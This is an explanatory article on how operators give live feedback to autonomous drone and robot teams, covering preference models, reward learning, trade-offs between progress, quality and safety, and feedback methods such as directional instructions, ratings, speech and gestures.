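# Live human feedback in the control of autonomous robot teams

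## Robot teams, their operators and the feedback loop

A robot team, usually called a multi-robot system in research papers, is a group of robots that coordinate their work on one task. Such teams search disaster sites, watch over buildings and move goods through warehouses. The robots steer themselves most of the time, while a person, the operator, supervises them. In some systems, the operator's judgement also affects how the robots move. For example, if the operator signals that drones are flying too fast or too close to a wall, the software changes their speed or distance. This feedback is *live* when people give it while the robots act and the system uses it before the mission ends.

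"Coordinated" has a fairly exact meaning here, which *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems* (Karam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) explains with the example of robots in a warehouse. Robots that each fetch a package at random cooperate, because they share a goal, but two of them may head for the same box. They coordinate once each robot broadcasts which box it is heading for and the others plan around that. Collaboration goes further and requires a joint task, such as moving a crate too heavy for any one robot. Drones that search in formation are coordinated in this sense, because each drone's position limits where the others can fly. One remark from the operator, such as "spread out", therefore changes the motion of the whole team.

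### One operator, several robots

The main reason to give one person several robots is to reduce staffing costs. US approvals for flying drones beyond the pilot's line of sight used to be based on one pilot per drone, so a police department needed ten pilots to fly ten drones at once. In March 2026 the drone maker Skydio announced that twelve public safety agencies, including the New York City Police Department, may let one pilot operate up to four of its drones. According to the news site DroneXL (2026), staffing and cost, rather than technology, have held such programmes back. Permission is still an exception to the rules. In 2026 the FAA, the US aviation regulator, had to waive a standing rule so that one person could operate several small drones at once.

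The number of robots one person can handle, known as *fan-out*, depends on how long each robot can work without help. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality display for supervising drone fleets, describes the two quantities usually used to estimate it: activity time, roughly how long a robot keeps working usefully after an instruction, and interaction time, how long the instruction takes to give. If a drone works for sixty seconds after a ten-second instruction, one operator can keep about six drones busy. However, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) note in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that fan-out varies so widely with the task, the interface and the robots' behaviour that a universal figure is impractical.

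One trained person can supervise about 100 robots. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied a US military research exercise of November 2021 in which one commander at a time deployed about that many ground and aerial robots in a mock town. Their workload algorithm classed the commander as overloaded in 3.2% of 12,181 estimates. Only two people took the role, both with training, so the exercise doesn't show how an ordinary user would cope. It also depended on the commander not having to drive individual vehicles. Adams told Oregon State University that a commander instead selects a play and makes minor adjustments to it, like a quarterback in American football.

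### Why designers cannot fix the trade-off in advance

Robots that find their own way still need motion settings, which specify how fast, how high and how far apart the team travels. Each setting involves a trade-off. Flying fast advances the search (task progress), but flying low and slowly shows the ground in more detail (task quality). Staying well away from buildings protects the drones (robot safety) but gives them a poorer view of whatever is beside the walls.

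Two search-and-rescue systems from one laboratory at Kent State University in Ohio tackle this trade-off. Huang, Luo and Liu (2021), in *Meta Preference Learning for Fast User Adaptation in Human-Supervisory Multi-Robot Deployments*, simulated an earthquake site of 400 metres by 400 metres, where five drones fly as a flock and look for victims, fire and smoke. Four settings govern the flock:

- the smallest distance between drones, from 2 to 5 metres
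- the flying height, up to 30 metres
- the speed, from 3 to 8 metres per second
- the smallest distance to obstacles, up to 3 metres

In *Reactive Multi-Robot Navigation in Outdoor Environments Through Uncertainty-Aware Active Learning*, Huang, Zang and colleagues (2024) sent five drones over a simulated flood site of the same size, with city streets, a bridge, forest and parkland. They also added the shape of the formation as a fifth setting. The earlier system is named after its method, Meta Preference Learning, and its successor is called PLBA, short for "preference landscape learning and behavior-adjusting". Neither evaluation used physical drones.

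In the earthquake study, Huang and colleagues worked with about 20 volunteers and identified three types of user with different priorities. Aggressive users put progress far ahead of quality and safety, reserved users put safety far ahead of the other two, and medium users weigh all three equally. A speed that satisfies an aggressive operator is therefore unacceptable to a reserved one. In the flood study, the difficulty is the terrain. Flying fast is suitable over a lake but reckless in a forest, and Huang and colleagues stress that nobody can fully determine what a disaster site is like before the robots get there.

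A designer could not cover every case with a table of rules, such as fast over open ground and slow among obstacles, because the table would need a separate column for every operator and would have no row for the kind of place the flood had just created. Some limits do belong in the design from the start, such as a distance below which a collision becomes likely. Within those limits, the robots can fly with many different settings, and the right one depends on the person and the place.

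### Commands, interventions, ratings and preferences

An operator can influence a team in several ways, and they differ in how much they reveal about what the operator wants.

A **command** is an instruction to do something now, such as search the north bank or return to base. In *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), a system that has not yet been tested in human trials, an operator writes a single sentence ("I need to check the houses; one of them might be on fire") and several simulated drones carry out the mission. The plays in the military exercise were also commands. A command of this kind gives the robots a goal but little or no guidance on how boldly to pursue it.

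In an **intervention**, the operator takes over or redirects a robot. According to DroneXL, Skydio's software lets a pilot take manual control of any single drone with one click. In *HELP* (2026), a method for improving robots' skills through supervised practice, two people look after twelve robots. One walks the floor and flags robots that need help; the other, wearing a virtual-reality headset, receives a flagged robot's camera feed and steers the robot remotely. Each takeover deals with the immediate problem and also shows that something was going wrong, though it may not show what.

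A **rating** is a number or label that a person gives to say how good some behaviour is. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale from 1 to 10. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) uses ratings between −1 and 1 that 50 people gave moment by moment as they watched a simulated agent in three games. Ratings are quick to give, but a low one could mean that the speed, the height or something else was wrong. In the earthquake system, the operator instead gives directional instructions ("more", "less" or "keep") for one setting at a time. These are more specific than ratings, and the operator does not have to name a height in metres.

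A **preference** lies behind all of these. It is how the operator wants the team to behave in a given situation, and the robots' software has to infer it from what the operator does. Suppose an operator takes over a drone that is skirting a wall, gives the next close pass a low rating, and asks for more distance in the street after that. The three acts look different and express one preference: more clearance near buildings. (Many papers also use "preference" for a single verdict that behaviour A was better than behaviour B. "Comparison" is the less confusing word for that.)

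People teach robots in other ways too. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) lists demonstrations, in which a person shows the robot how to do the task, and physical corrections, in which a person moves the robot by hand onto a better path. Physical corrections are impractical for someone watching five drones from a distance.

### What changes when the feedback is live

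Much of the research on learning from human judgement collects it offline, by having people watch two recordings of a robot's behaviour and pick the better one. They can take their time, and one wrong answer among thousands does little harm because no robot acts on it until much later.

A live operator has far less time. A drone flying at 8 metres per second covers 40 metres in five seconds, a tenth of the width of the simulated disaster site. If the operator takes five seconds to answer, the answer may be about a place the team has already left.

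Operators also have limited attention. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) describes a typical display as camera feeds from several robots side by side on one screen, watched by one person who must notice the important events and step in. In its study, gaze patterns differed from person to person with only two robots on screen. According to *FleetScape*, as the fleet grows, operators also have to switch between single drones and the mission as a whole. An operator's judgment of the whole team may therefore reflect the one drone they happened to be watching.

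Recent strain also seems to linger. Hunt and colleagues showed 34 people series of short clips in which the size of a simulated drone swarm rose, fell or stayed the same from one clip to the next. After a slight fall, people tended to report at least as much workload as they did for a swarm that had already been that size in the previous clip. The effect was modest, faded with larger changes and hardly affected accuracy, but it suggests that an operator's condition can differ even when the scene is the same.

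Live feedback takes effect immediately, before anyone can review it. If an operator watching the drone over open water says "faster", the drone beside the bridge speeds up too. However, the operator also sees the result within seconds and can take the instruction back, an advantage that offline feedback collection lacks.

### Once around the loop

In PLBA, the software first obtains a map and plans a path with A*, a standard algorithm for finding short routes. It then works through the points along that path, which might take the team from flying over open water into a narrow street.

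1. **Sense the situation.** The system describes the place in numbers: what the surroundings look like, what state the drones are in, and how the drones stand in relation to what is around them.
2. **Predict the preference.** A preference model, which is a learned function, turns this description into the values that the operator would probably want for each motion setting. It also yields a predictive variance, a number for how uncertain the prediction is. If the model has learned mostly from open water, the variance in the street should be high.
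3. **Ask if unsure.** When the variance exceeds a threshold, the system requests guidance, and the operator's answer revises the predicted values. Below the threshold the drones carry on without troubling anyone.
4. **Adjust the motion.** The software finds the largest obstacle-free space around the team, fits the formation and the other settings into it, and the drones fly on. A preference for wide spacing may have to give way here, because the street is only so wide.
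5. **Update the model.** The operator's answer becomes a new example to learn from, so that the next narrow street should call for less help.

Meta Preference Learning, the earlier system, follows a similar cycle without the uncertainty test. It makes a prediction and flies accordingly, and the operator corrects the flight with directional instructions when something looks wrong. The operator therefore has to notice bad predictions, whereas PLBA leaves part of that task to the software. Meta Preference Learning learns with a neural network, while PLBA uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts from similar past cases.

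### Reinforcement learning and reward models

Much of the other work on live feedback comes from reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and error. An agent, a program that controls a robot or simulated character, tries actions and receives a number, called the reward, that rates the results. Training adjusts the agent's *policy*, the rule it uses to choose its next action, to increase the rewards. Most of this work concerns a single agent, and Mattson (2026) notes in *Multi-Robot Learning from Human Feedback* that researchers have not yet fully extended these ideas to teams.

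Some rewards are easy to write as a formula, such as a point for each victim found and a penalty for each crash. "Search carefully but don't dawdle" is harder. For goals like this, a program can learn a *reward model*, a function that scores behaviour as a person would. People judge a limited sample of behaviour, the program fits the reward model to their judgements, and the policy then trains on the model's scores for as long as necessary without anyone watching. A preference model instead predicts what the operator would want in a given situation, such as a speed of 4 metres per second. Both drone systems use preference models with a flight controller that engineers designed, and neither trains a policy by reinforcement learning.

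To learn scores from comparisons, researchers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the reward model gives behaviour A the score r_A and behaviour B the score r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

where exp is the exponential function. Take scores of 2 and 1. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, the probability is 7.39 / 10.11, or about 73%. Only the gap between the scores counts, so 12 and 11 give the same result. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

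Training uses the formula in reverse, starting from the choices people made and searching for scores that make those choices likely. Each comparison adds a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the penalty is about 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, so a less likely choice changes the scores more. Metz and colleagues also multiply the scores by a factor, β, that expresses how reliably people pick the better option. At β = 0 both options are equally likely, and at β = 2 the probability of choosing A in the example rises from 73% to 88%.

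The formula compares two behaviours, but a live operator usually sees only one at a time. Drones cannot, for example, pass a bridge both quickly and slowly at the same moment. Ji and Chen therefore build the pairs afterwards, from ratings that the same person gave within five seconds of each other.

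## What the operator judges: task progress, task quality and robot safety

An operator may tell a team of drones to slow down out of fear that they will miss someone in the rubble or that they will hit a wall. In their earthquake study, Huang and colleagues sort such concerns into three criteria and represent each with one or two motion settings.

| Criterion | Meaning | Motion setting | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
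| Task progress | total time the mission needs | flying speed | 3 to 8 m/s |
| | | distance between drones | 2 to 5 m |
| Task quality | how finely the drones inspect the ground | flying height | 0 to 30 m |
| Robot safety | how far the drones stay from obstacles | smallest distance to obstacles | 0 to 3 m |

The distance between drones counts towards task progress because a team that spreads out sweeps a wider strip of ground. Robot safety is both the criterion the operator judges and the setting.

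The study's aggressive and reserved user profiles rank these criteria in opposite orders, with quality second in both, and the medium profile ranks all three equally. This leaves out four of the six possible orders, including both that put quality first. An operator who would accept a slow search and a scratched drone to get a close look under a collapsed roof doesn't fit any of the profiles.

The volunteers also gave each profile a range of values for every setting in four situations, depending on whether the drones were near an obstacle and whether they were near a target, such as a possible victim or a fire. Huang and colleagues then drew about 20,000 artificial users from these ranges, roughly a third for each profile. These artificial users therefore reflect how about 20 people imagined aggressive, medium and reserved operators would fly.

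### From types of person to types of terrain

In the flood study, Huang and colleagues keep the three criteria but tie preferences to the terrain, which they classify by how many obstacles it contains. Open space, such as a lake or park, suits aggressive flying, while cluttered terrain, such as a forest, calls for reserved flying. Structured terrain, such as a city, also has many obstacles, but they follow a regular layout with clear boundaries.

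Twenty volunteers gave 1,764 pieces of feedback, spread about evenly over eight environments. For each environment, Huang and colleagues calculated the mean and variance of the preferred value for each setting. The preference model's inputs describe the situation but don't identify the operator, so disagreement between people shows up as variance, much like noise in one person's answers. If half the volunteers want 4 metres per second in a forest and the other half want 6, the mean is 5, a speed neither group prefers.

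The earthquake system already accounted for the location by using the positions of obstacles and targets as inputs. The main change in the flood system is that it no longer distinguishes between kinds of operator, so it has to rely on live answers to adjust from the average operator to the current one.

### How well the settings represent the criteria

Speed is an unreliable measure of progress. *Take Me Home, Wi-Fi Drone* (2026) describes a drone that finds missing people through their phones. A phone needs time to scan for networks and connect, so a drone that passes too quickly can miss it and may have to come back. In one test the drone searched a 400 by 400 metre area, the same size as both simulated disaster sites, at 2 metres per second, which is slower than the lowest speed in the earthquake study.

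Flying height affects all three criteria. The review *Active Visual Perception* (2025) explains that images from high up cover a lot of ground but make people look small, while flying low covers a narrower strip and brings the drone closer to obstacles. Suppose five drones fly side by side, 2 metres apart, each with a camera pointing straight down and a 60-degree field of view. From a height of 3 metres, the team sees a strip about 11 metres wide. From 30 metres, the strip is about 43 metres wide. Increasing the spacing to 5 metres at that height widens the strip only to about 55 metres. In this example, raising the drones helps progress more than spreading them out, although the earthquake study counts height under quality.

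Height is also an imperfect measure of quality. *TDBench* (2025), a test of how well AI models interpret images taken from above, placed simulated cameras at heights from 5 to 150 metres over the same scenes. Detection generally became less accurate with height, but a very low camera may capture only part of a large object.

A field experiment offers a better measure. Dumenčić, Lanča and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment*, had drones search for 78 volunteers on a mountain in Croatia, with one drone per search. Their software keeps a running total, c, for every point on the ground. The total grows for as long as the camera can see the point, and it grows faster when the detection software is more likely to recognise a person there. If m₀ is the initial probability that someone is at that point, the probability that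 someone is there and still undetected is

m = m₀ × exp(−c)

Suppose that one pass over a clearing gives c = 0.7. Since exp(−0.7) is about 0.5, half of the initial probability remains. At half the speed, the camera sees the clearing for twice as long, so c is 1.4 and about a quarter remains. Two fast passes have the same effect as one slow pass and take the same flying time. What matters is how much probability the team removes per minute, and this depends on speed, height and the view together. (The formula flatters fast flight a little, since Dumenčić and colleagues note that speed can also reduce image quality.)

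Their drones stayed at least 35 metres above the terrain, to allow for trees and errors in the elevation map. The simulated earthquake drones flew no higher than 30 metres. The trade-off between a close look and a safe distance may therefore be quite different over real wilderness.

"Robot safety" is the narrowest of the three criteria because it measures only how far the drones are from obstacles. A team that hovers 3 metres from every wall, directly above a group of survivors, gets the best possible value. Aviation regulators are mainly concerned with the people below. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, sets its safety target for people and aircraft not involved in the flight in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). For people on the ground, the target is fewer than one death per million flight hours. The first estimate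 of this risk depends on the drone's size, its maximum speed and how many people are below. Speed is therefore part of EASA's safety assessment, but the earthquake study counts it only as progress.

Neither definition fully covers collisions between drones. EASA leaves them to future revisions of its method and expects anyone who flies several drones to have a plan for keeping them apart. In the earthquake study, the distance between drones counts towards progress, although the flight controller pushes drones apart when they get too close.

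### Weighted sums and hard limits

Even with perfect measures, someone has to decide how much progress is worth a given loss of safety. The simplest method is a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by its importance and adds the results. The following example compares two plans with invented scores between 0 and 1.

| | Progress | Quality | Safety | Sum with weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Sum with weights 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 |
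|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| Plan B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

Plan A scores higher under the first set of weights, which suits an aggressive operator, and plan B scores higher under the second, which suits a reserved one. With equal weights, plan B scores higher, by 0.67 to 0.57. Both plans have the same quality, so the choice depends only on the ratio of the progress weight to the safety weight. Plan A scores higher when that ratio is above 1.75.

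So far this is only a difference in preference, but a weighted sum also lets a gain on one criterion make up for any loss on another. With the aggressive weights, a plan that scores 0.94 for progress, 0.6 for quality and 0 for safety gets 0.744. This is slightly more than plan A, so the operator would be accepting a near-certain crash for a slightly faster search.

Reinforcement learning has the same problem when engineers add safety to the reward as a penalty. *FAITH* (2026), which presents a method for keeping safety separate from the task, gives the usual formula as r − β × max(h, 0), where r is the task reward, h is positive when the robot breaks a safety condition, and β is the weight of the penalty. Safety and task performance then compete during training, and improving one can undo progress in the other.

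By contrast, a hard limit that requires every plan to score at least 0.4 for safety rules out plan A for everyone, including the aggressive operator. Preferences then decide only among the remaining plans.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for limits of this kind in the training of neural networks. One of their reasons is that a weight has no meaning on its own. Anyone can check whether drones stay "at least 1 metre from any wall", but no one can tell from a safety weight of 0.3 how close they will fly. Someone can also relax the requirement by lowering the weight, which looks like routine tuning. Finding the right weight can be slow, too. In one of their examples, it took seven full training runs to meet a stated limit, while a method that used the limit directly needed one.

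They also point out that a weighted sum can miss a good compromise whatever the weights. Suppose a plan C scores 0.65 for progress, 0.6 for quality and 0.5 for safety. It beats A only if the safety weight is at least 0.83 times the progress weight, and it beats B only if the safety weight is at most 0.375 times the progress weight. No weights satisfy both conditions, so a weighted sum never selects C. With a safety floor of 0.4, however, C is the fastest plan allowed, and the aggressive operator would choose it over B by 0.62 to 0.57.

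Hard limits also have drawbacks. If a street is too narrow for any route to keep the required distance, the team must stop or go around. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard limits where a single violation, such as a collision, would be catastrophic, but notes that they need accurate models and make robots more cautious. Soft penalties suit preferences and small, recoverable errors, such as flying slightly too fast. Ramirez and colleagues also accept weights for preferences. The Croatian search used both approaches. It set a fixed minimum height, and its controller balanced speed against a target height above that minimum.

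Huang and colleagues reject weighted sums in both of their studies, but for another reason. They argue that fixed feature weights cannot capture how an operator's preferences change with the situation. Their models therefore predict the motion settings directly from the situation, without scoring the three criteria. This allows more flexible preferences but doesn't provide a hard limit. The range for obstacle distance starts at 0 metres, so an operator could still ask for no clearance, and the system needs a separate rule to reject such requests.

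### Targets and limits together

Operators often have both a target value and a limit they will not go beyond. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, Chen, Truong and colleagues (2026) call these the *soft bound* and the *hard bound*. Their main example is brachytherapy, a cancer treatment that places a radiation source inside the body. A clinician may want the radiation to cover more than 95% of the tumour and refuse any plan that covers less than 90%. For the bladder, the clinician may want a dose below 513 centigrays and refuse anything above 601. A drone operator could similarly ask for 2 metres of clearance from buildings and forbid less than 1 metre.

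The software shows a few possible plans, and the user responds by moving one bound. The software treats each stated bound as an imprecise indication of what the user wants, updates its estimate and suggests new plans. It also searches slightly beyond the bounds, in case relaxing one a little would bring a large improvement.

Chen and colleagues tested the method with 21 online participants, who chose magazine cover images by balancing realism against vivid colour. Participants trusted it more than ranking images or comparing them in pairs, and found that it expressed their preferences better. It also took more mental effort, averaging 3.75 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.25 to 3.00 for the other methods. Separately, an expert used it to plan treatments from the records of three real patients, with 30 minutes for each. On a scale where the clinically approved plan scores 1, the expert's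 plans averaged 1.11, compared with about 0.8 for the other methods.

None of these users had to answer while a robot was moving. The extra effort would be a serious drawback for someone watching five drones, so it would make sense to set the hard bounds before take-off and adjust only the targets during flight.

### Teachers with conflicting aims

Two people may also want different things from the same robot. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate reward model for each person who gives feedback. It then trains six policies, each balancing those people's scores differently, and users can choose the one that suits them.

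The main experiments used simulated agents that worked alone, including a lunar lander, a running figure and a robot arm that closed a drawer. The teachers were programs with conflicting aims, such as running fast and saving energy. Adikari and colleagues compared LEMUR with two simpler approaches. One trained a single reward model on all the teachers' feedback, and the other averaged the separate reward models. Both made almost no progress. The scoring somewhat favours LEMUR, because each teacher's result comes from whichever policy suits that teacher best, while a method with only one policy has to satisfy both teachers.

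The authors themselves acted as teachers in a small test with human feedback. One preferred fast running and the other calm, low-effort movement, and each made 200 comparisons between short videos in under half an hour. Trained on the first teacher's feedback alone, the simulated runner took long, bounding strides. The second teacher's feedback produced a low crouch that covered less ground, and LEMUR produced a policy in between. The test shows that human comparisons can work, but the authors knew exactly what the method needed, which ordinary users would not.

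If the result carries over to drone teams, averaging the feedback of aggressive and reserved operators is a poor idea. A set of ready-made policies would let the team switch policies when the operator changes. However, LEMUR's main version still combines the teachers' scores in weighted sums, so it can miss compromises like plan C. It also has no hard safety limit.

### Asking about progress

People can also judge one criterion directly. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, compared two kinds of rating from 0 to 100. One asked how much of a task was complete, and the other asked in general how good the robot's behaviour was. In their main online study, two groups of 18 people watched recordings of a single robot arm making tea, and each group gave one kind of rating. These are the average ratings at the end of each recording:

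| What the arm did | Progress | General rating |
|---|---|---|
| Did everything correctly | 91.5 | 95.1 |
| Dropped the cup onto the table instead of placing it, but finished | 89.0 | 62.7 |
| Failed to pick up the stirrer and stirred without it | 61.3 | 23.1 |
| Missed the stirrer, then went back for it | 94.1 | 82.0 |
| Dropped the cup at the start and failed | 23.4 | 91.0 |

The general and progress ratings differ most clearly in the last row, which shows the failed attempt. The general raters gave it almost full marks, apparently because the arm performed its final movements well, while the progress raters took into account that most of the task remained undone. The progress raters also agreed with each other more, with an average standard deviation between raters of 15.6 points, compared with 28.3 for the general ratings. This gap was smaller in the other flawed recordings, and the evidence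 for it was weak in the two that involved the stirrer.

A second study, done in person, had a similar result. Forty passers-by steered a robot arm to put toppings on ice cream, then rated a replay of their own attempt. The spread was 11.6 points for progress ratings and 25.5 for general ones. In the online tests, progress ratings took no more time or effort than general ratings.

A progress rating doesn't measure how well or how safely the robot works. Dropping the cup onto the table lowered the general rating by more than 30 points but barely affected the progress rating. A drone that scrapes along a wall while it continues its search could also keep a high progress rating. Yu and colleagues measure how much of the task is complete, while Huang and colleagues measure how long it takes. A system would have to compare progress ratings over time to calculate the speed of the mission. If they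 rise from 40 to 50 in two minutes, the team is advancing by five points a minute.

Software can now also estimate progress from video. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys these methods, a growing number of which use vision-language models, AI models that process both images and text. Many methods learn from recordings of successful attempts and assume that later images show more progress. That assumption doesn't always hold in a search, because the team may fly for a long time without finding anyone, and a street looks much the same whether or not the drones have already searched it. Large models can also be too slow to use at every step of a robot's control.

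In a drone search, calculating the area covered from the flight path is simpler than having the operator estimate it. The operator can then focus on what the flight path doesn't show, such as whether the images are clear enough and whether the drones are flying too close to a building.

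## How feedback is collected while the robots are working

An operator's sense that a drone is too close to a wall must be converted into something more definite, usually a number, before the software can use it. Each form of feedback does this differently, and some lose much of what the operator meant or take up attention that the operator needs for watching the team.

### More, less or keep

In the earthquake system, the operator gives directional instructions for one setting at a time. Huang and colleagues define them by comparing the value the operator prefers, h, with the team's current value, R:

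- +1 ("more") if h is greater than R by more than 0.1
- 0 ("keep") if h and R differ by at most 0.1
- −1 ("less") otherwise

The software multiplies the instruction by 0.1 and adds the result to the preference model's prediction. The sum becomes the new training label, the value the model should learn to predict. One "more" therefore sets the label 0.1 above the original prediction.

Huang and colleagues don't give a unit for the 0.1. Suppose it means a tenth of a setting's range, which is 0.5 metres per second for speed. The operator wants 6 metres per second and the drones are flying at 4.5. One "more" brings them to 5 and another to 5.5. The gap is now exactly 0.1 of the range, so the next instruction is "keep", and the team stays slightly slower than the operator wants. If the drones had started at 3 metres per second, the first instruction would still have been "more". The instruction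 gives the direction of the error but not its size, so the operator has to repeat it.

Each instruction takes little thought, and the operator doesn't need to know what 6 metres per second looks like. But the effort accumulates over repeated instructions, and an average phase of correction in the evaluation lasted 12.6 steps. Huang and colleagues treat shorter and fewer corrections as evidence of a lighter mental load, but did not measure workload itself.

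Directional instructions also cannot express a condition that links two settings, such as "fly lower, but only if you slow down". They don't suit the shape of a formation either, because a line is not "more" or "less" than a circle.

### Stating the preferred value

In the flood system by Huang and colleagues, the operator gives preferred values directly. When the model is too uncertain, the operator's guidance revises the predicted spacing, height, speed, obstacle distance and formation. An operator who wants 4 metres per second can say so once instead of repeating "less", and the model learns the size of its error as well as the direction.

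This is more demanding for the operator, who may have to judge five quantities while the drones are moving. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot always determine their own preferences accurately. They don't describe a screen, slider or voice interface for entering the values, or report how long an answer took, so the attention required is unknown.

A single value also doesn't show how much the operator cares about it. An operator who would accept any speed from 3 to 6 metres per second and one who insists on exactly 4 may both enter 4. The soft and hard bounds used in cancer treatment planning record this difference, but they take more effort to set.

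### Rating from moment to moment

People can give a continuous rating without knowing anything about the settings. In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), people watched a simulated agent play a game and rated it by hovering a mouse pointer over a rating window. The pointer's position gave a number between −1 and 1 at every step.

GUIDE adds this number to the reward that the game itself provides:

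total reward = human rating + task reward

In one game, the agent searches a maze for treasure. It loses 1 point for every step and gains 10 for reaching the treasure, so a step into a dead end gets the same score as a step into a promising corridor. If the person rates the first −0.6 and the second +0.6, adding the ratings to the game's reward gives −1.6 and −0.4, and the agent can learn the difference long before it finds any treasure. However, someone who leaves the pointer at +1 completely cancels the 1-point penalty for each step, so the agent has much less reason to hurry.

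While the person rates the agent, a neural network learns to predict the ratings from what the agent saw and did. After ten minutes the person stops, and the network supplies the ratings for another ten minutes of training. The agent keeps improving without supervision if the network has learned what the person meant.

Fifty adults with no training in the method took part. The ratings made little difference in a bowling game. In a treasure hunt and a game of hide-and-seek, agents trained with ratings had success rates up to 30 percent higher than agents trained with the same learning algorithm but no ratings, and they matched those agents' performance in half the training time.

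Participants who scored higher on six short tests, including mental rotation and reaction time, tended to train better agents. The strength of this link is unclear because the paper gives a correlation coefficient of 7.522, and such coefficients cannot exceed 1.

Ratings always lag behind the behaviour they refer to. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this by shifting all ratings back by 2 seconds in bowling and 1 second in the maze games, delays they estimated by trying the tasks themselves. For a drone flying at 8 metres per second, a one-second error in this correction would attach the rating to a point 8 metres from the correct one.

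The main drawback is that the operator must watch one agent constantly. With five drones, the operator would have to either give one rating for the whole team, which wouldn't identify the drone at fault, or try to keep five ratings going at once. Neither method would identify which setting was wrong.

A less demanding option is to rate a whole stretch of behaviour with a label such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) train a reward model using only the order of these labels, so raters don't have to decide how much better "good" is than "neutral". The people who rated two robotic tasks in their study reported a low mental workload. A drone operator could give one such label at the end of each street, but too late to change how the drones flew through it.

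### Choosing between two recordings

Choosing the better of two recordings is a common way to train reward models, but it is poorly suited to a live mission. Kharyal and colleagues point out that each choice gives only one bit of information, as much as a yes or no. A rating with five levels can give up to about 2.3 bits. A comparison is also purely relative. If one recording shows a drone scraping a wall and the other shows it hitting a tree, the person can call them equal but cannot say that both are unacceptable.

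A bigger problem is that the robots keep moving while the operator is looking at recordings instead of the live camera feeds.

A live operator also rarely has two comparable flights to choose from, so Ji and Chen construct comparisons from ratings. Direct comparisons make more sense before take-off, when an operator could choose between simulated flights to give the preference model a starting point.

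### Speaking to the robots

Speech lets an operator name what is wrong. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines speech with physical corrections to a single robot. In its main example, a simulated car approaches traffic cones, and the driver turns the wheel and says "Stay away from the cones!" The turn alone is ambiguous, because it also takes the car out of its lane and perhaps towards a puddle. The car chooses its route by a weighted sum of features such as distance to cones, distance to puddles and speed. The software has to work out which weights the driver wants to change.

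A large language model, an AI model that processes text, first marks the features that the remark concerns. It then proposes a change, s, to each of their weights, along with a confidence, m, between 0 and 1. The software combines this with c, the change that the steering suggests. With the method's scaling constants set to 1, the formula for a marked feature is approximately

change in weight = (v × c + s) / (v + 1), where v = (1 − m) / m

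Suppose the steering suggests changing a weight by 0.4 and the remark suggests changing it by 1. If the confidence is 0.9, v is about 0.11 and the weight changes by 0.94, close to the remark's 1. A vague "Be careful!" might have a confidence of only 0.2. Then v is 4 and the weight changes by 0.52, much closer to the steering's 0.4. The weights of unmarked features hardly change.

Processing one remark took roughly 3 to 6 seconds. Capturing the audio took about one second, transcribing it took one or two, and two calls to the language model took the rest. Abi Nader and colleagues expect faster models to bring the delay below a second. Fifteen non-experts tried the method in a driving simulator and found it easier to understand than steering corrections alone, but not significantly easier to use.

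Speech works less well when a remark doesn't correspond to any feature. Some participants said things like "move to the right lane", which names a manoeuvre rather than something to value or avoid. The method then relies more on the steering. An operator who only talks to five drones gives no steering for the method to use. In a simulated test, the method did worse when the language model received the remark without any information about the physical correction.

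### Describing new behaviour

Language can also change the program that the robots run. *Auto-HSI* (Nazzari, Cerisara and colleagues, 2026) lets an operator demonstrate a hand gesture to a camera and describe how a robot swarm should respond. A language model then writes the code. During operation, the software recognises each gesture and broadcasts its label to the robots without using the language model. The gestures are closer to commands than to ratings, but the operator decides what the commands are and can revise them during the mission.

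One demonstration included two such revisions. The operator stopped the simulated robots and asked for two new gestures, one to stretch the formation vertically and one to stretch it horizontally. This update took 62 seconds. Both gestures produced the same movement, so the operator explained that they should differ, and a second update changed one line of code in 25 seconds. The software checks that new code is valid before sending it to the robots, but this check cannot detect valid code that does the wrong thing. In a separate test, 91.4% of 270 generated programs produced the intended behaviour. The figure was about 69% for new formation shapes with less detailed descriptions.

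A minute's pause is acceptable for ground robots that can stand still. Drones that can hover could also wait, but they would use up battery power and search time. Because of this delay, generated code is better suited to adding a missing behaviour than to making small corrections such as "a little slower".

Operating the swarm by gesture could also be demanding. Three people each completed three tasks with 50 simulated robots, both with and without random errors in the wheel speeds. In the hardest case, which included wheel errors, one person needed 205 gestures in 12 minutes, or one every 3.5 seconds, to make the robots push two balls into two goals. Without the errors, the same person had needed 26 gestures in about two minutes. The operators saw the whole swarm from above, a view that Nazzari and colleagues consider highly unlikely in real missions.

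### Brain signals and other implicit feedback

All these methods require the operator to do something extra. Implicit feedback comes from signals that people produce anyway. One such signal is the error-related potential, a brain response that occurs when someone notices a mistake and that electrodes on the scalp can detect. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) trains a classifier to estimate the probability, p, that a short recording contains this response. The robot's reward from the person is 1 − p, so an 80% probability gives a reward of 0.2.

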